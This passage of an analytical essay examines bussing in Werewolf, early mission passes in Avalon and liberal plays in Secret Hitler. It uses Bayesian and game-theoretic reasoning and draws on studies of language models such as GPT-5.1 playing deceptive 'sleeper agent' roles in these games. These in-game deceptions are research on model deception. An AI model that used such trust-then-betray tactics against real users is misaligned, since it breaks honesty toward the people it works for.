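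Wolves also won more often when they bussed later in the game. Akamine attributes this to wolves making up a larger share of the remaining players by then. Another explanation is that a wolf can denounce a partner on the fifth day only if both are still alive, and wolves with two members left at that point are probably already doing well. The figures don't show that a given pair of wolves would improve their chances by waiting.

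Both experiments tested a risky kind of bussing, because the wolf also had to pose as the seer. Ito and Grimbergen explain that when three people claim to be the seer, they are usually the real seer, a wolf and the possessed, so picking one of them at random finds a wolf about 33 per cent of the time. If no wolf claims the role, the village has to find three wolves among 14 players, and a random pick succeeds only about 21 per cent of the time. Some villages execute everyone who claims to be the seer, one after another, so a false seer there will die however good the verdicts are.

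Yoshino's analysis of contest games is consistent with this. He compared the wolf side's win rate in games with and without certain actions, including claiming to be the seer, giving false results and killing someone who had claimed to be the seer. Only the killing was associated with a higher win rate. These actions may not have caused the differences, since programs may have claimed to be the seer when they were already in trouble. But if takeda's ordinary wolves didn't usually make the claim, part of Akamine's 8-point loss may have come from the claim and not from losing the partner. A wolf who joined an ordinary vote against a partner would avoid any loss from the claim, but neither experiment tested this.

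### The tactic or the opponents

The programs playing the villagers may also not have rated the wolf as more credible after the betrayal. Goto's plan could work only if the medium announced the result and the other programs then raised the seer's credibility. If their code did not do this after a correct verdict, C was no higher than B, and betraying a partner who might have survived was sure to leave the wolves worse off.

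Ito and Grimbergen observe that the contest programs were written around conventional strategies and on the assumption that only the wolves' side lies. A correct accusation could in principle fool such a program very easily, but only if the program keeps track of whose accusations were right. Fixed sentence patterns also limited what a busser could do. Human wolves try to get credit by arguing well and persuading the village, which a program can hardly do by announcing a verdict.

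Win rates alone can't settle the matter because they combine the loss of the partner with whatever the survivor gained. To separate the two, one could compare how often the village votes out the surviving wolf after a betrayal with how often it votes out a lone wolf who never betrayed anyone. One could also repeat the same betrayals against villagers programmed to reward a correct accusation. If the wolves still did worse, the problem would be the tactic itself rather than how the villagers responded to it.

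In their own experiment, Ito and Grimbergen tested self-sacrifice only with villagers. They modified a contest-winning program called Udon (饂飩) to draw the vote onto itself on the first day if the seer had not yet found a wolf. The village won 84.1 per cent of 1,000 games with the tactic and 79.1 per cent of 1,000 games without it. With that many games, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points.

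The villager's offer also differs from bussing in that it helps the village even if nobody trusts anybody more afterwards, because it protects the seer and the medium from a random vote. In a separate simulation where the guard drew the votes and everyone complied, drawing them late in the game lowered the village's win rate, because by then the village had no votes to waste.

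## How much a vote against a wolf proves

A wolf who votes out a partner gains only if the village trusts that wolf more afterwards. Many villages do, reasoning that wolves protect each other, so a player who voted out a wolf is a villager. MafiaScum Wiki, where "scum" means wolves, phrases this argument as a question: "why would a Mafia member try to get his own scum partner eliminated?"

If wolves never voted against each other, a vote against a wolf would prove that the voter isn't a wolf. If they occasionally do, the vote is still evidence, but its strength depends on how often villagers vote against wolves as well as how often wolves do.

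### Do wolves protect wolves?

*Hidden in Plain Text* uses this premise to explain another of GPT-4-Turbo's wrong guesses. In one game the two mafia members were Stevie and River. The model correctly named River but chose Elliot, a villager, as the other, citing in part Elliot's accusation and vote against River. The paper objects that it is "atypical for mafia players to vote against one another", since this hurts their own chances. The premise held for Elliot, but the paper doesn't report how often mafia members voted against each other in its 35 games.

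By contrast, people who play the game describe wolves voting against each other. One reader commenting at Econlib (2011), an economics website, would vote with the villagers whenever the villagers were sure of the other wolf's guilt, to create some distance from that wolf. In *Ready?*, a Werewolf thread on a forum for student doctors, a player argues against the view that a wolf who avoids bussing is bound to lose, so some groups apparently consider bussing almost compulsory.

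Jesus.Spartaculous (2024), a Mafia player on the webDiplomacy forum, searched old games there until finding ten in which the village had voted out a wolf on the first day. In nine of them, at least one other wolf had also voted for that wolf. Jesus.Spartaculous then estimated how many wolves would be among those voters by chance, multiplying the number of voters by the share of wolves among the players who could have voted for the dead wolf. Most of the games had more wolves among the voters than expected.

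Ten games from one forum are a small sample, and some of these votes were probably only distancing, because the partner was going to be voted out anyway. The sample also leaves out every game in which the first vote removed a villager, so it may exaggerate how often wolves vote for each other in general. But these are the right games for judging the voters when a village has just voted out a wolf, because the villages in the sample were in the same position.

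It can also be hard to tell who voted a wolf out. In three of the ten games, a villager started the vote and later switched to another target, so the final list of votes made it look as if a wolf had started it.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose seven players, two of them wolves, have just voted out a wolf, and the game has revealed the dead player's role. A villager among the six players left knows their own role, so for them, each of the other five has a 20 per cent chance of being the remaining wolf.

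One of the five voted for the dead wolf. Suppose that when a village votes out a wolf, each villager has a 60 per cent chance of having voted for that wolf, and the wolf's partner has a 30 per cent chance. Of 100 players in this person's position, 20 would be wolves and 80 would be villagers. Six of the wolves and 48 of the villagers would have voted for the dead wolf, for a total of 54. The chance that this voter is a wolf is therefore 6/54, or 11 per cent.

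Written as a formula, with the bar standing for "given", this is

P(wolf | vote) = P(wolf) × P(vote | wolf) / [P(wolf) × P(vote | wolf) + P(villager) × P(vote | villager)]

With the numbers filled in, it is 0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.06/0.54.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the probability of the vote if the player is a wolf, divided by its probability if the player is a villager. Here it is 0.3/0.6, or one half. Before the vote, the odds that the player was a wolf were 1 to 4. Multiplying by one half gives odds of 1 to 8, or a one in nine chance that the player is a wolf.

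| How often a partner votes for the wolf | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion of a player who did | Suspicion of a player who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 38% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 11% | 30% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |

In every row, villagers vote for the wolf 60 per cent of the time. Even if a wolf votes against a partner in three games out of ten, the vote still lowers suspicion of the voter, because villagers cast it twice as often. If wolves cast it as often as villagers do, it proves nothing, and if they cast it more often, it raises suspicion. Testing the common argument therefore requires comparing the two rates. Showing that wolves sometimes bus, or that they usually don't, isn't enough to settle it.

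The ratio is always 1 under the public random draw that Braverman and colleagues propose, because wolves and villagers vote alike. It is infinite when Wang's wolves refuse to vote for the player drawn, because no villager would refuse.

### Using everyone's votes

The table shows the effect of one player's vote on its own. But exactly one of the five other players is a wolf, so if one becomes less suspicious, somebody else must become more so. Suppose four of the five voted for the dead wolf, and a wolf would vote for its partner 30 per cent of the time. Each of the four has a 13 per cent probability of being the wolf, and the one who voted elsewhere has a 47 per cent probability. If all five voted for the dead wolf, each stays at 20 per cent, because the vote doesn't distinguish between them.

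Some language models have had trouble with this kind of constraint. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle about five Avalon players, two of them spies. Alice and Bob fail a mission together, and so do Carol and Dave. Each pair must include a spy, so Eve is certainly loyal. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this, while larger models could solve it.

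A village should also be wary of putting anyone's suspicion at exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the new ratio, so odds of zero stay at zero, and a village that has fully cleared a busser can't correct the mistake however strangely the busser behaves later. Knight runs into a related difficulty with his fixed voting order for *The Traitors*. If everyone is expected to follow the order, a player who breaks it has done something with a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Knight has to assume that the loyal players believe anyone who breaks the order is a traitor until the role reveal proves otherwise.

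### Where the rates come from

The 60 and 30 per cent are invented. In a real game, a villager would have to estimate the rates from earlier games, ideally with the same players.

Rahimirad and colleagues did this on a large scale for Avalon. They trained a small neural network on more than 100,000 games from two online sites, leaving out the conversation, to estimate how likely a player is to be evil given the teams, votes and mission results so far. A separate calculation combines the estimates for all the players, using the fact that exactly two are evil. The language model only writes the messages and judges whether the conversation should raise or lower a suspicion. They found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough for decent predictions, which is far more than a group of friends will play.

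Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, used Bayes' rule to estimate from a player's messages in the game Mafia how likely that player was to be mafia. They recruited 460 people online to play by text and analysed 44 of the games. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict each message from the conversation before it and the writer's role. Their program calculates how probable a player's messages would be if the player were mafia and if they were a villager, then combines the two results with the share of players who are mafia. The models they tested tended to rate mafia members as more suspicious than villagers, but not accurately enough to identify them reliably.

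Ibraheem and colleagues left votes out of the calculation, but their figures do give a likelihood ratio for silence. Three of the 87 mafia members (3 per cent) said nothing for the whole game, compared with 69 of the 334 villagers (21 per cent), a ratio of about one sixth. Silence therefore cut the chance that a player was mafia from 21 per cent to 4 per cent, which makes it much better evidence of innocence than the vote in the example with the 30 per cent rate. It would probably stop being useful evidence as soon as players heard about it, because a wolf can keep quiet as easily as anyone else.

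Jesus.Spartaculous used the ten old games to judge the voters in a new one. Sixteen players, three of them wolves, could have voted for the wolf who died, and seven did. By chance, about 1.3 of those seven would be wolves, but Jesus.Spartaculous guessed that two were. If that was right, two of the three wolves (67 per cent) voted for their partner, compared with five of the 13 villagers (38 per cent), a ratio of about 1.7. A vote for the dead wolf would then raise the probability that a player was a wolf from 19 per cent to 29 per cent, and not voting for the dead wolf would lower it to 11 per cent. In a group with habits like these, voting against a wolf is evidence that the voter is also a wolf, contrary to the common argument.

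### Why no fixed reading is safe

Even well-measured rates can go out of date, because wolves can work out how the village reads votes and change what they do.

In a seven-player game where a wolf's partner is in moderate danger, bussing is worthwhile under the wolves' break-even rule if the surviving wolf goes on to win more than about 66 per cent of the time. If the village always clears players who voted for a wolf, the surviving wolf is never voted out and always wins, so wolves should bus at every opportunity. But once all wolves do, a player who voted for the dead wolf has a 29 per cent chance of being the remaining wolf, so the village is clearing players it should suspect more than average.

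Now suppose the villagers stop treating a vote for a wolf as evidence of loyalty. The surviving wolf then wins only 53 per cent of the time, so bussing is no longer worthwhile and wolves stop doing it. From then on only villagers vote for wolves, so such a vote proves loyalty, even though the villagers are ignoring it. Once they notice this and start trusting those voters again, wolves have a reason to go back to bussing.

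A village could go further and treat every vote against a wolf as a sign of guilt. That would discourage bussing, but it would also cast suspicion on villagers who correctly voted against a wolf.

This is the circular guessing that players call WIFOM. Crayola227, in *Crayola's WW Diatribes*, gives an example from games in which the wolves can convert a villager into a wolf. A player whom the seer has cleared looks ideal because everybody trusts them. But the village can see that too and will suspect them, so a quiet player may be better. Or the wolves could pick somebody already under suspicion, because nobody would expect them to waste a conversion that way. Crayola227 thinks it is worth listing the candidates and watching how they behave, but warns that anyone who reads too much into the guesses will go mad.

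Two Japanese studies of three-player Werewolf found that this kind of reasoning need not settle on one strategy. In the master's thesis *3者間人狼における他者の投票行動を考慮した戦略の検討*, Tamai (玉井, 2020) worked out how a rational player would vote after predicting the other players' votes. When Tamai repeated the prediction many times, the same strategies recurred at regular intervals. In *進化シミュレーションを用いた3人人狼の分析*, Osawa, Wang and Sato (2017) simulated strategies competing and evolving. Lying took over for a time, but no strategy lasted. Three players are too few for a game with two wolves, so these results concern guessing about guesses in general, not bussing.

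### How the guessing can end

The obvious objection to using votes as evidence is that any vote can be interpreted in opposite ways, and nobody knows how many steps ahead the other side has thought. On this view, a vote against a wolf is worthless as evidence.

In *WIFOM*, a post on the forum of the games shop GOG, ZFR (2018) works through a simpler case that does have an answer. A criminal running from a policeman can take a dark alley or a well-lit boulevard. If they go different ways, the criminal escapes. The policeman always catches the criminal if both take the boulevard, but only half the time if both take the alley. The alley looks better for the criminal, so the policeman will expect him to take it, which makes the boulevard look better, and so on without end.

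The criminal can end this by choosing at random and taking the alley two times in three. If the policeman goes to the boulevard, he catches the criminal one time in three. If he goes to the alley, he meets the criminal two times in three and catches him half of those times, so his overall chance is still one in three. Thinking more steps ahead therefore doesn't help him. The policeman should also choose the alley two times in three, so that the criminal can't take advantage of him. In this mixed-strategy equilibrium, each side randomises and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

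Wolves can bus in some games and not in others, while the village gives moderate trust to players who voted against a wolf. The more often wolves bus, the less trust those votes earn, until bussing is no longer worth losing a teammate. When wolves then bus less often, the votes earn more trust and bussing becomes worthwhile again.

Another forum member, bler144, replied to ZFR that players in a real game rarely know the payoffs, or even that there is a dark alley. That is a fair objection to calculating an exact mixture. But a villager interpreting a vote needs only the two rates to apply Bayes' rule, and can start by estimating them roughly from how the group usually behaves.

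### Why the cost matters

Finding an equilibrium doesn't show that votes are still informative when players follow it. The usual reply to sceptics is that wolves lose a teammate when they bus, so they can't do it every time, and a vote against a wolf must therefore remain some evidence of loyalty. The numbers from the seven-player game support this, but only if the village behaves in a certain way.

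Suppose the village acts in proportion to its suspicions, so that a player who looks half as suspicious as average is voted out half as often. The wolves' break-even rule gives the highest risk the surviving wolf can face before bussing stops helping the wolves. Wolves will bus more often until the players who voted against a wolf look suspicious enough to face that risk. The table again uses the assumption that villagers vote for the wolf 60 per cent of the time.

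| Partner's position | Survivor's risk at break-even, compared with chance | Suspicion of a player who voted for the wolf | How often wolves bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| In danger | 70% | 14% | 39% |
| Safe | 26% | 5% | 13% |

Wolves vote against a doomed partner as often as villagers do, because they would lose that partner anyway, so the vote is no evidence that the voter is a villager. Crayola227 similarly warns that wolves are happy to repeat obvious truths and back moves the village was going to make anyway. Wolves rarely turn on a safe partner, because losing one hurts their chances of winning. In the experiment that Akamine reports, Goto's programmed wolves won far less often when they bussed. A player who brings down an unsuspected wolf has therefore earned a good deal of trust.

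However, a village might always go after whoever looks most suspicious instead of responding in proportion. In the middle row, a player who did not vote for the dead wolf has a 28 per cent chance of being the remaining wolf, compared with 14 per cent for a player who did. Such a village would target only the players who had not voted for the wolf while any of them were left, so a busser would be almost completely safe. Bussing would then benefit wolves greatly, and they would do it more and more until they voted for their partners as often as villagers did. The vote would then be worthless as evidence, even though the wolves would still lose a teammate.

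A vote against a wolf is guaranteed to be informative only when no amount of trust could make up for losing a teammate, as with six voters, two wolves and a partner nobody suspects. Wolves who understand their position won't bus there, so someone who leads the village to the hidden wolf is very likely a villager. In less extreme cases, the vote is still useful if the village uses it to adjust its suspicions and doesn't treat it as proof. Real villages probably fall somewhere between these two responses, because several people with different opinions each have a vote.

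The timing and wording of a vote against a wolf may also help the village judge whether the vote was honest.

### The village is still rid of a wolf

A village that wrongly trusts a busser can still benefit from the bussed wolf's death. In the seven-player game with random voting, the village wins 13 per cent of the time if the first vote removes a villager and 47 per cent if it removes a wolf. If the wolf died because its partner turned on it, and the village's trust in that partner halves the partner's risk of removal at each later vote, the village wins 25 per cent of the time. That is 22 points lower than without the misplaced trust, but almost twice the village's chance when the first vote removes a villager and leaves both wolves alive.

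This holds only if the dead wolf would otherwise have survived. If the village was going to vote that wolf out anyway, it gained nothing from the partner's vote, and any undeserved trust in the partner only hurts the village. The village always loses if it clears the partner completely and never reconsiders.

Villagers who have good reason to think a player is a wolf should still vote that player out, even if the lead accuser may be a wolf too. They can decide the next day how far to trust the accuser.

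## Spies who let missions succeed in Avalon

An Avalon spy can earn trust by letting an early mission succeed, without turning on a teammate. This gives the loyal side one of the three successes it needs, but the spy has a better chance of being on later teams and sabotaging their missions. Human players call this being a "sleeper agent", according to Ellawela, who counted how often GPT-5.1 did it.

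### What a pass costs

The spies need three of at most five missions to fail, so they can let two succeed but not a third. Each success they allow therefore hurts their position more than the one before.

To see how much more, suppose the loyal side ignores all evidence and picks every team at random. In a five-player game, a two-person team then includes a spy 70 per cent of the time, and a three-person team 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the spies sabotage every mission they can except the one in question. This leaves aside the guess at Merlin.

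| Mission | Successes so far | Spies' chance after sabotage | Spies' chance after a pass | Cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Second | 1 | 94% | 57% | 37 points |
| Third | 2 | 81% | 0% | 81 points |

Spies lose less by letting a mission succeed if an earlier one has failed. If the first two missions brought one success and one failure, spies lose 18 points by letting the third succeed, because they can still win by sabotaging the last two.

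Against opponents this careless, spies gain almost nothing by letting the first mission succeed, even though they give up little by doing so. Sabotage already gives them a 99 per cent chance of winning, so a guaranteed place on every later team would add less than a percentage point. Letting an early mission succeed makes sense only if the other players learn something from a failed one.

### What sabotage gives away

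A fail card on a two-person team reveals the spy to a loyal teammate, but players outside the team learn less. Suppose spies always sabotage, and the first mission turns up one fail card. A loyal outsider can work out that one of the two team members is a spy, and so is one of the other two players. But each of those four had a 50 per cent chance of being a spy before the mission and still does, so the card doesn't help the outsider choose between the two team members, who are accusing each other.

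A pass avoids that quarrel and makes the next sabotage harder to trace. Suppose Ann and Ben complete the first mission, Cara joins them for the second, and it fails with one fail card. Dan, who is loyal, sits out both missions with Ella. Assume that each spy passes the first mission 36 per cent of the time, that a lone spy always sabotages the second, and that two spies together produce exactly one fail card half the time. Dan should now put the probability of being a spy at 63 per cent for Cara and 28 per cent each for Ann and Ben. Without the first mission, it would be 44 per cent for all three. If Ann is a spy, her early pass has moved much of the blame to Cara.

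In economics, *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this kind of patience. Someone must decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, and can judge only by the adviser's past actions. An enemy therefore gives accurate information while the stakes are low and deceives when they are high. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation.

Letting a mission succeed early follows the same logic, since it hurts the spies little at first and a great deal later. But the spies need three failed missions, so one well-timed betrayal isn't enough, and a spy who waits too long runs out of missions. A spy may be able to exploit the team's trust more than once, because a fail card from a three-person team doesn't show who played it.

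Avalon is a short game, which limits the value of a reputation. A spy who lets the first mission succeed has at most four more missions in which to benefit from the trust gained. By contrast, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a patient player who meets a series of short-term opponents and announces each move in advance. That player can do very well by becoming known for honesty, provided the opponents are unsure which moves are currently possible.

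### Two spies on the same team

A random three-person team includes both spies 30 per cent of the time, and a random two-person team 10 per cent of the time. When both spies are on a team, they want to play exactly one fail card between them, which is enough to make the mission fail. But they choose their cards privately and independently under the rules in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019), which introduced DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon.

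If two spies each pass 36 per cent of the time, they produce exactly one fail card in 46 per cent of cases. They both sabotage in another 41 per cent and both pass in 13 per cent. Even the best independent strategy, tossing a coin, produces the desired single fail card only half the time.

Two fail cards from a two-person team expose both spies. From a three-person team, they prove that both players left off the team are loyal. If both spies play success cards, the mission succeeds, though neither spy may have intended that. The other players can't tell this accident from a spy deliberately letting an early mission succeed, and neither can a researcher who looks only at the mission's result.

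A fixed rule would solve the problem, such as one where the spy sitting closer to the leader's left always sabotages. The spies would have to know the rule before the game, though, because they can't discuss it openly. In Ellawela's program, the spies could confer only after the loyal side's third success, when they had to identify Merlin.

### Merlin as a second chance

The spies can still win after three successful missions if the Assassin names Merlin. A random guess among the three loyal players is right a third of the time, so letting a mission succeed reduces the spies' chance of winning by a third less than in the random-team example. The reduction is now 6 percentage points for the first mission, 25 for the second and 54 for the third. It is smaller still if the spies are good at spotting Merlin, so they can let missions succeed more often.

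Passing can also affect how much the Assassin learns about who Merlin is. After a failure, the loyal side has to try a different team, and its choices may show whose advice it is following. If every mission succeeds, Merlin has less reason to intervene. An early pass could therefore make the Assassin's final guess less likely to be right, and it also brings the spies one success closer to depending on that guess.

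### What exact solutions show

Christiano (2018), in *Solving avalon with whispering*, analysed Avalon assuming that players can whisper to each other unnoticed. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, reproduced his results by computer and solved several harder versions. With perfect play, the loyal side wins 30 per cent of five-player games without Merlin and 67 per cent with Merlin.

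These solutions give the loyal players a great advantage in organisation. Because they are the majority, they can use cryptography to pool what they know, as if a trusted referee were choosing every team. The spies know the referee's strategy in advance and respond as well as they can.

Carminati and colleagues also prove that, in the five-player game, the loyal side's chance of winning stays the same if both two-person missions succeed automatically. Spies who play perfectly therefore lose nothing by letting the first mission succeed.

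In the version without Merlin, the referee secretly chooses three different groups of three players. It sends the first group on missions, or two of its members when a mission needs only two players, until a mission fails. It then does the same with the second group and, after another failure, the third. If one of these groups contains all the loyal players, at most two missions can fail, and the loyal side wins. Otherwise, the spies can sabotage all three groups. The referee tries three of the ten possible groups, so the loyal side has a 30 per cent chance of winning.

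The spies need one failure in each group of missions, so they can let a group's smaller mission succeed and sabotage the three-person mission after it instead. If they let both small missions succeed, they must sabotage all three larger ones to win.

Letting a mission succeed doesn't win the spies any trust either. If a group succeeds and a later mission drawn from it fails, the referee can act as though the original group had failed. Against opponents like these, the spies lose nothing by playing a success card on the first mission, so doing so isn't a sacrifice.

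In the six-player game, the same result holds only for the first mission. Carminati and colleagues construct a strategy for the loyal players against which the spies do at least as well by passing that mission as by sabotaging it. Spies who sabotage it see only part of the next group the referee had planned, while spies who wait and sabotage the second mission see the whole group, which may help them identify Merlin.

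Another of their solutions shows how sabotage can expose Merlin. Both spies in this version are Mordreds, so Merlin cannot see them. The referee sends Merlin and one other player on all three large missions and changes only the third member. If the first large mission succeeds, the Assassin has a one in three chance of finding Merlin. If it fails and a later one succeeds, only two players have been on both teams, and the chance rises to one in two.

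This leak is also why a shortcut in Christiano's analysis doesn't work for every version of Avalon. He assumed that the two smallest missions would always succeed. That assumption is safe without Merlin, or if the loyal side never reveals anything about Merlin. In six-player games with a Mordred, though, removing both missions slightly changes the loyal side's chance of winning. Christiano also proposed a simpler game for people to play. In *Simplifying avalon* (2018), he argues that many of Avalon's complications stop mattering once everyone plays well enough.

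In *Solving Resistance*, an amateur analysis, Panchekha wrote a program to solve the version of the game without Merlin. Readers found that the program did not properly check whether spies should always sabotage. Panchekha then published a correction saying that they should not always do so, and that many of the original conclusions were therefore wrong.

None of this gives a passing rate for ordinary games. People talk in public and do not run cryptographic protocols, so a pass can hurt the spies and also earn them trust. GPT-5.1's loyal players were also far from perfect. The spies won 12 of the 20 five-player games in Ellawela's comparison of play with and without memory. In his five-player version, perfect loyal play wins every set of missions and loses only when the Assassin guesses Merlin, which happens one time in three.

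### What a successful mission proves

Suppose the first two-person mission succeeds, and a loyal player who wasn't on it wants to know whether to trust the team. Two of the other four players are spies, so each team member had a 50 per cent chance of being a spy before the mission.

There are six possible pairs of spies. One pair leaves the team with no spies, four put one spy on it, and one puts both there. If each spy passes independently with probability p, Bayes' rule gives the new probability for either member:

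P(spy | success) = (2p + p²) / (1 + 4p + p²)

The table uses two rates from Ellawela's results, 36 and 75 per cent, only as illustrations, because he counted games rather than individual cards.

| How often a spy passes | Outsider's suspicion of each member | Chance that the team includes a spy | A loyal member's suspicion of their teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 36% | 33% | 61% | 26% |
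| 75% | 45% | 78% | 43% |
| Always | 50% | 83% | 50% |

If spies pass 36 per cent of the time, a success is good evidence that any given member is loyal, but the team still probably includes a spy. A leader who sends the same pair again because "it worked last time" takes a larger risk than one would expect from the individual figures. If spies pass 75 per cent of the time, a success is hardly evidence of loyalty.

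The formula assumes that two spies on the same team don't coordinate. If they always played exactly one fail card between them, a successful team could never include both. Suspicion of each member would then be 30 per cent at the lower passing rate and 38 per cent at the higher one.

A five-player game has only three loyal players, so a three-person team that leaves one of them out must include a spy. If that team's mission succeeds, the excluded loyal player knows that a spy let it succeed. Early in the game, spies can hide this much better on a two-person team.

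A simpler way to track suspicion is to score each mission. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in 250 simulated Avalon games built to train models to detect deception. Its program lowers each team member's suspicion score by 0.3 after a success and raises it by 1.0 after a failure, so a player needs four successes to make up for one failure. This weights failure too heavily relative to success on the first mission. If spies pass 36 per cent of the time, a success lowers an outsider's suspicion of each member by 17 percentage points, while a single fail card raises it by only 8. Saad and colleagues fixed the mission results before generating the games, so their corpus can't show how often spies choose to pass.

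### How often GPT-5.1 passed

Ellawela ran 188 games in four sets. In the first, the same five players played 50 games, with memory of earlier ones. The next two sets, one with memory and one without, had 60 games each and covered every group size from five to ten players. The last set was 18 five-player games in which he varied GPT-5.1's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does before it answers. All the other games used low effort.

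In the last set, spies passed early in none of the six low-effort games, five of the six medium-effort games and four of the six high-effort games. Ellawela reports early passes in 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort (36 per cent). He concludes that more reasoning lets spies plan further ahead and wait for a better moment to betray the others.

| Reasoning effort | Average time per decision | Games with an early pass | Loyal side completed three missions | Spies won |
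|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 | 3 or 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The last two columns are not in Ellawela's paper but follow from his figures for the Merlin guess. The Assassin made three or four guesses at each effort level and was right 67, 75 and 100 per cent of the time. At low effort, 67 per cent must mean two correct guesses out of three, so the loyal side completed its missions in three games but won only one of them.

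Ellawela reports no link between passing early and winning, and there is no sign of one in these figures. Low-effort spies never passed early and medium-effort spies almost always did, yet both won the same number of games. The loyal side also completed its missions no less often when spies passed early. However, with only six games per effort level, a real benefit could easily go undetected.

The difference in passing itself is harder to put down to chance. Spies passed early in nine of the 12 games at medium or high effort, but in none of the six at low effort. If effort made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 0.9 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Comparing the same nine of 12 games with the 27 of 76 gives a figure of about 1.3 per cent.

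However, the test assumes that the games were independent, and they were not. Players in the last set remembered earlier games, so a spy who got away with an early pass could have encouraged another early pass later. Those six games may be closer to one long trial than to six separate ones. The low-effort result may also have been unusually low by chance. If the true rate were 36 per cent, six games in a row would have no early pass about 7 per cent of the time.

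The comparison group's 76 games also don't match the first three sets, which contain 50, 10 and 10 five-player games, or 70 in total. Adding the six low-effort games from the last set would make 76, but those are the games the group is being compared with. If they were included, the other 70 games had 27 early passes, a rate of 39 per cent.

Ellawela also doesn't define an early mission or say whether he accounted for games in which spies had no chance to pass. A random two-person team has no spy 30 per cent of the time. If only the first mission counted as early, spies would have had a chance to pass in about 53 of the 76 comparison games, and the 27 passes would be about half of those. If the second mission also counted, spies would have had a chance in almost every game.

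Some of the passes may not have been sacrifices, because a partner on the same team may have sabotaged the mission anyway. Ellawela doesn't separate these cases. His spies also had instructions to choose their cards strategically, so it's unclear from the counts alone how far the model came up with the idea of passing itself.

His clearest example is a medium-effort game in which a spy called Eve passed the first and third missions before sabotaging a later one. If both of those missions succeeded, the second must have failed, or the loyal side would already have had three successes. Eve's partner would then have sabotaged the second mission while Eve kept the other players' trust. The spies would still have needed the last two missions to fail.

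### Whether trust gets a player onto teams

Letting an early mission succeed helps a spy only if leaders choose people they trust. Ellawela looked for this effect across games, using the reviews that players wrote after each one. By the twentieth game of the long series, players had used positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" most often for Alice and Diana, and least often for Bob and Eve. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana together received 150 places on approved teams, 46 per cent more than the 103 that Bob and Eve received. Excluding places that leaders gave themselves, the difference was 38 per cent.

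This shows that some players got onto teams more often, but not that trust was the reason. Everyone learned the roles before writing the reviews, and they mostly used "straightforward" for players who had just been loyal, so a player who happened to draw more loyal roles could build a better reputation. The names also stayed the same throughout, so a model's tendency to pick the first name on a list could have favoured Alice. A reputation from earlier games also doesn't show how much a spy gains from letting a mission succeed in the current one.

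The players did learn some caution. One said it was "wary of repeating last game's mistake of over-trusting early success", and by game 35 Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Memory may have helped the loyal side, since spies won 40 of 60 games with it and 48 of 60 without it. But there was no difference in the five-player games, and the overall gap of eight games could be chance.

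### Fascists who enact liberal policies

In Secret Hitler, a similar game, the secret team can also enact the other side's policies. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, the players elect a president and a chancellor. The president draws three policy cards, discards one and passes two to the chancellor, who enacts one. Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. Fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three fascist policies have been enacted.

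A fascist chancellor with one card of each kind can enact the liberal policy to gain trust, much like a spy playing "success". But a chancellor with two liberal cards has no choice, so a liberal policy from a fascist isn't always a sacrifice. Fascists can also blame the draw when they enact a fascist policy. The deck starts with 11 fascist cards and six liberal ones, so even an honest president has about a 24 per cent chance of drawing three fascist cards on the first draw.

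In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) had five open models play against simple programmed opponents. He does not report how often fascists enacted liberal policies when they had a choice. His closest measure is how much a score of which side is ahead changes, on average, after a player has been in government. The average was negative for two of the five models when they played the fascist and for four when they played Hitler, meaning that they tended to help the liberals. Bauer takes this as a sign of poor deception, but a fascist who enacts a liberal policy to gain trust later would also lower the score at first, so the measure doesn't distinguish a sacrifice from a mistake.

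The models won between 80 and 97 per cent of their games as Hitler, compared with 24 to 59 per cent as the ordinary fascist. Bauer's explanation is that Hitler mainly needs to seem agreeable and get elected, which language models do well. Behaving like a liberal is most of Hitler's job, so it involves much less of a trade-off than letting an early mission succeed in Avalon.

Bauer also tested a prompt that told the fascist to play "like a cautious Liberal early" and Hitler to be indistinguishable from a liberal. Compared with the basic prompt, it lowered the win rate of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by 12 points as Hitler and by 1 point as the fascist, a change too small to mean much. Asking the same model to reason in writing before each move lowered its fascist win rate by 23 points, so extra reasoning doesn't always make a model a better traitor.

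Experienced human players enacted fascist policies more slowly than the models in the early rounds. This could mean that human fascists hold back, but it could also be because people rejected more governments, and a rejected government usually enacts nothing. Bauer's collection of human games, about 1,000 with chat and 25,000 without, could help distinguish between the two explanations.

A human passing rate for Avalon would be easier to calculate, because it doesn't require seeing the secret cards. Once the roles in a five-player game are public, we know that any spy on a successful mission passed, because one fail card would have made the mission fail. The 100,000 online games that Rahimirad and colleagues used to train their network would be a good source for counting these passes.

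## How language-model werewolves treat their partners

A wolf faces a harder choice than an Avalon spy, because a wolf who helps vote out their only partner has to play on alone. Foaster's benchmark, which began in 2025, offers the most direct evidence of how language models handle this choice. One model plays both wolves and another plays the whole village. In the first round, each pair of the seven models played ten matches and took turns as the wolves, so each model played the wolves in about 30 games. Foaster later added other models. All of them date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

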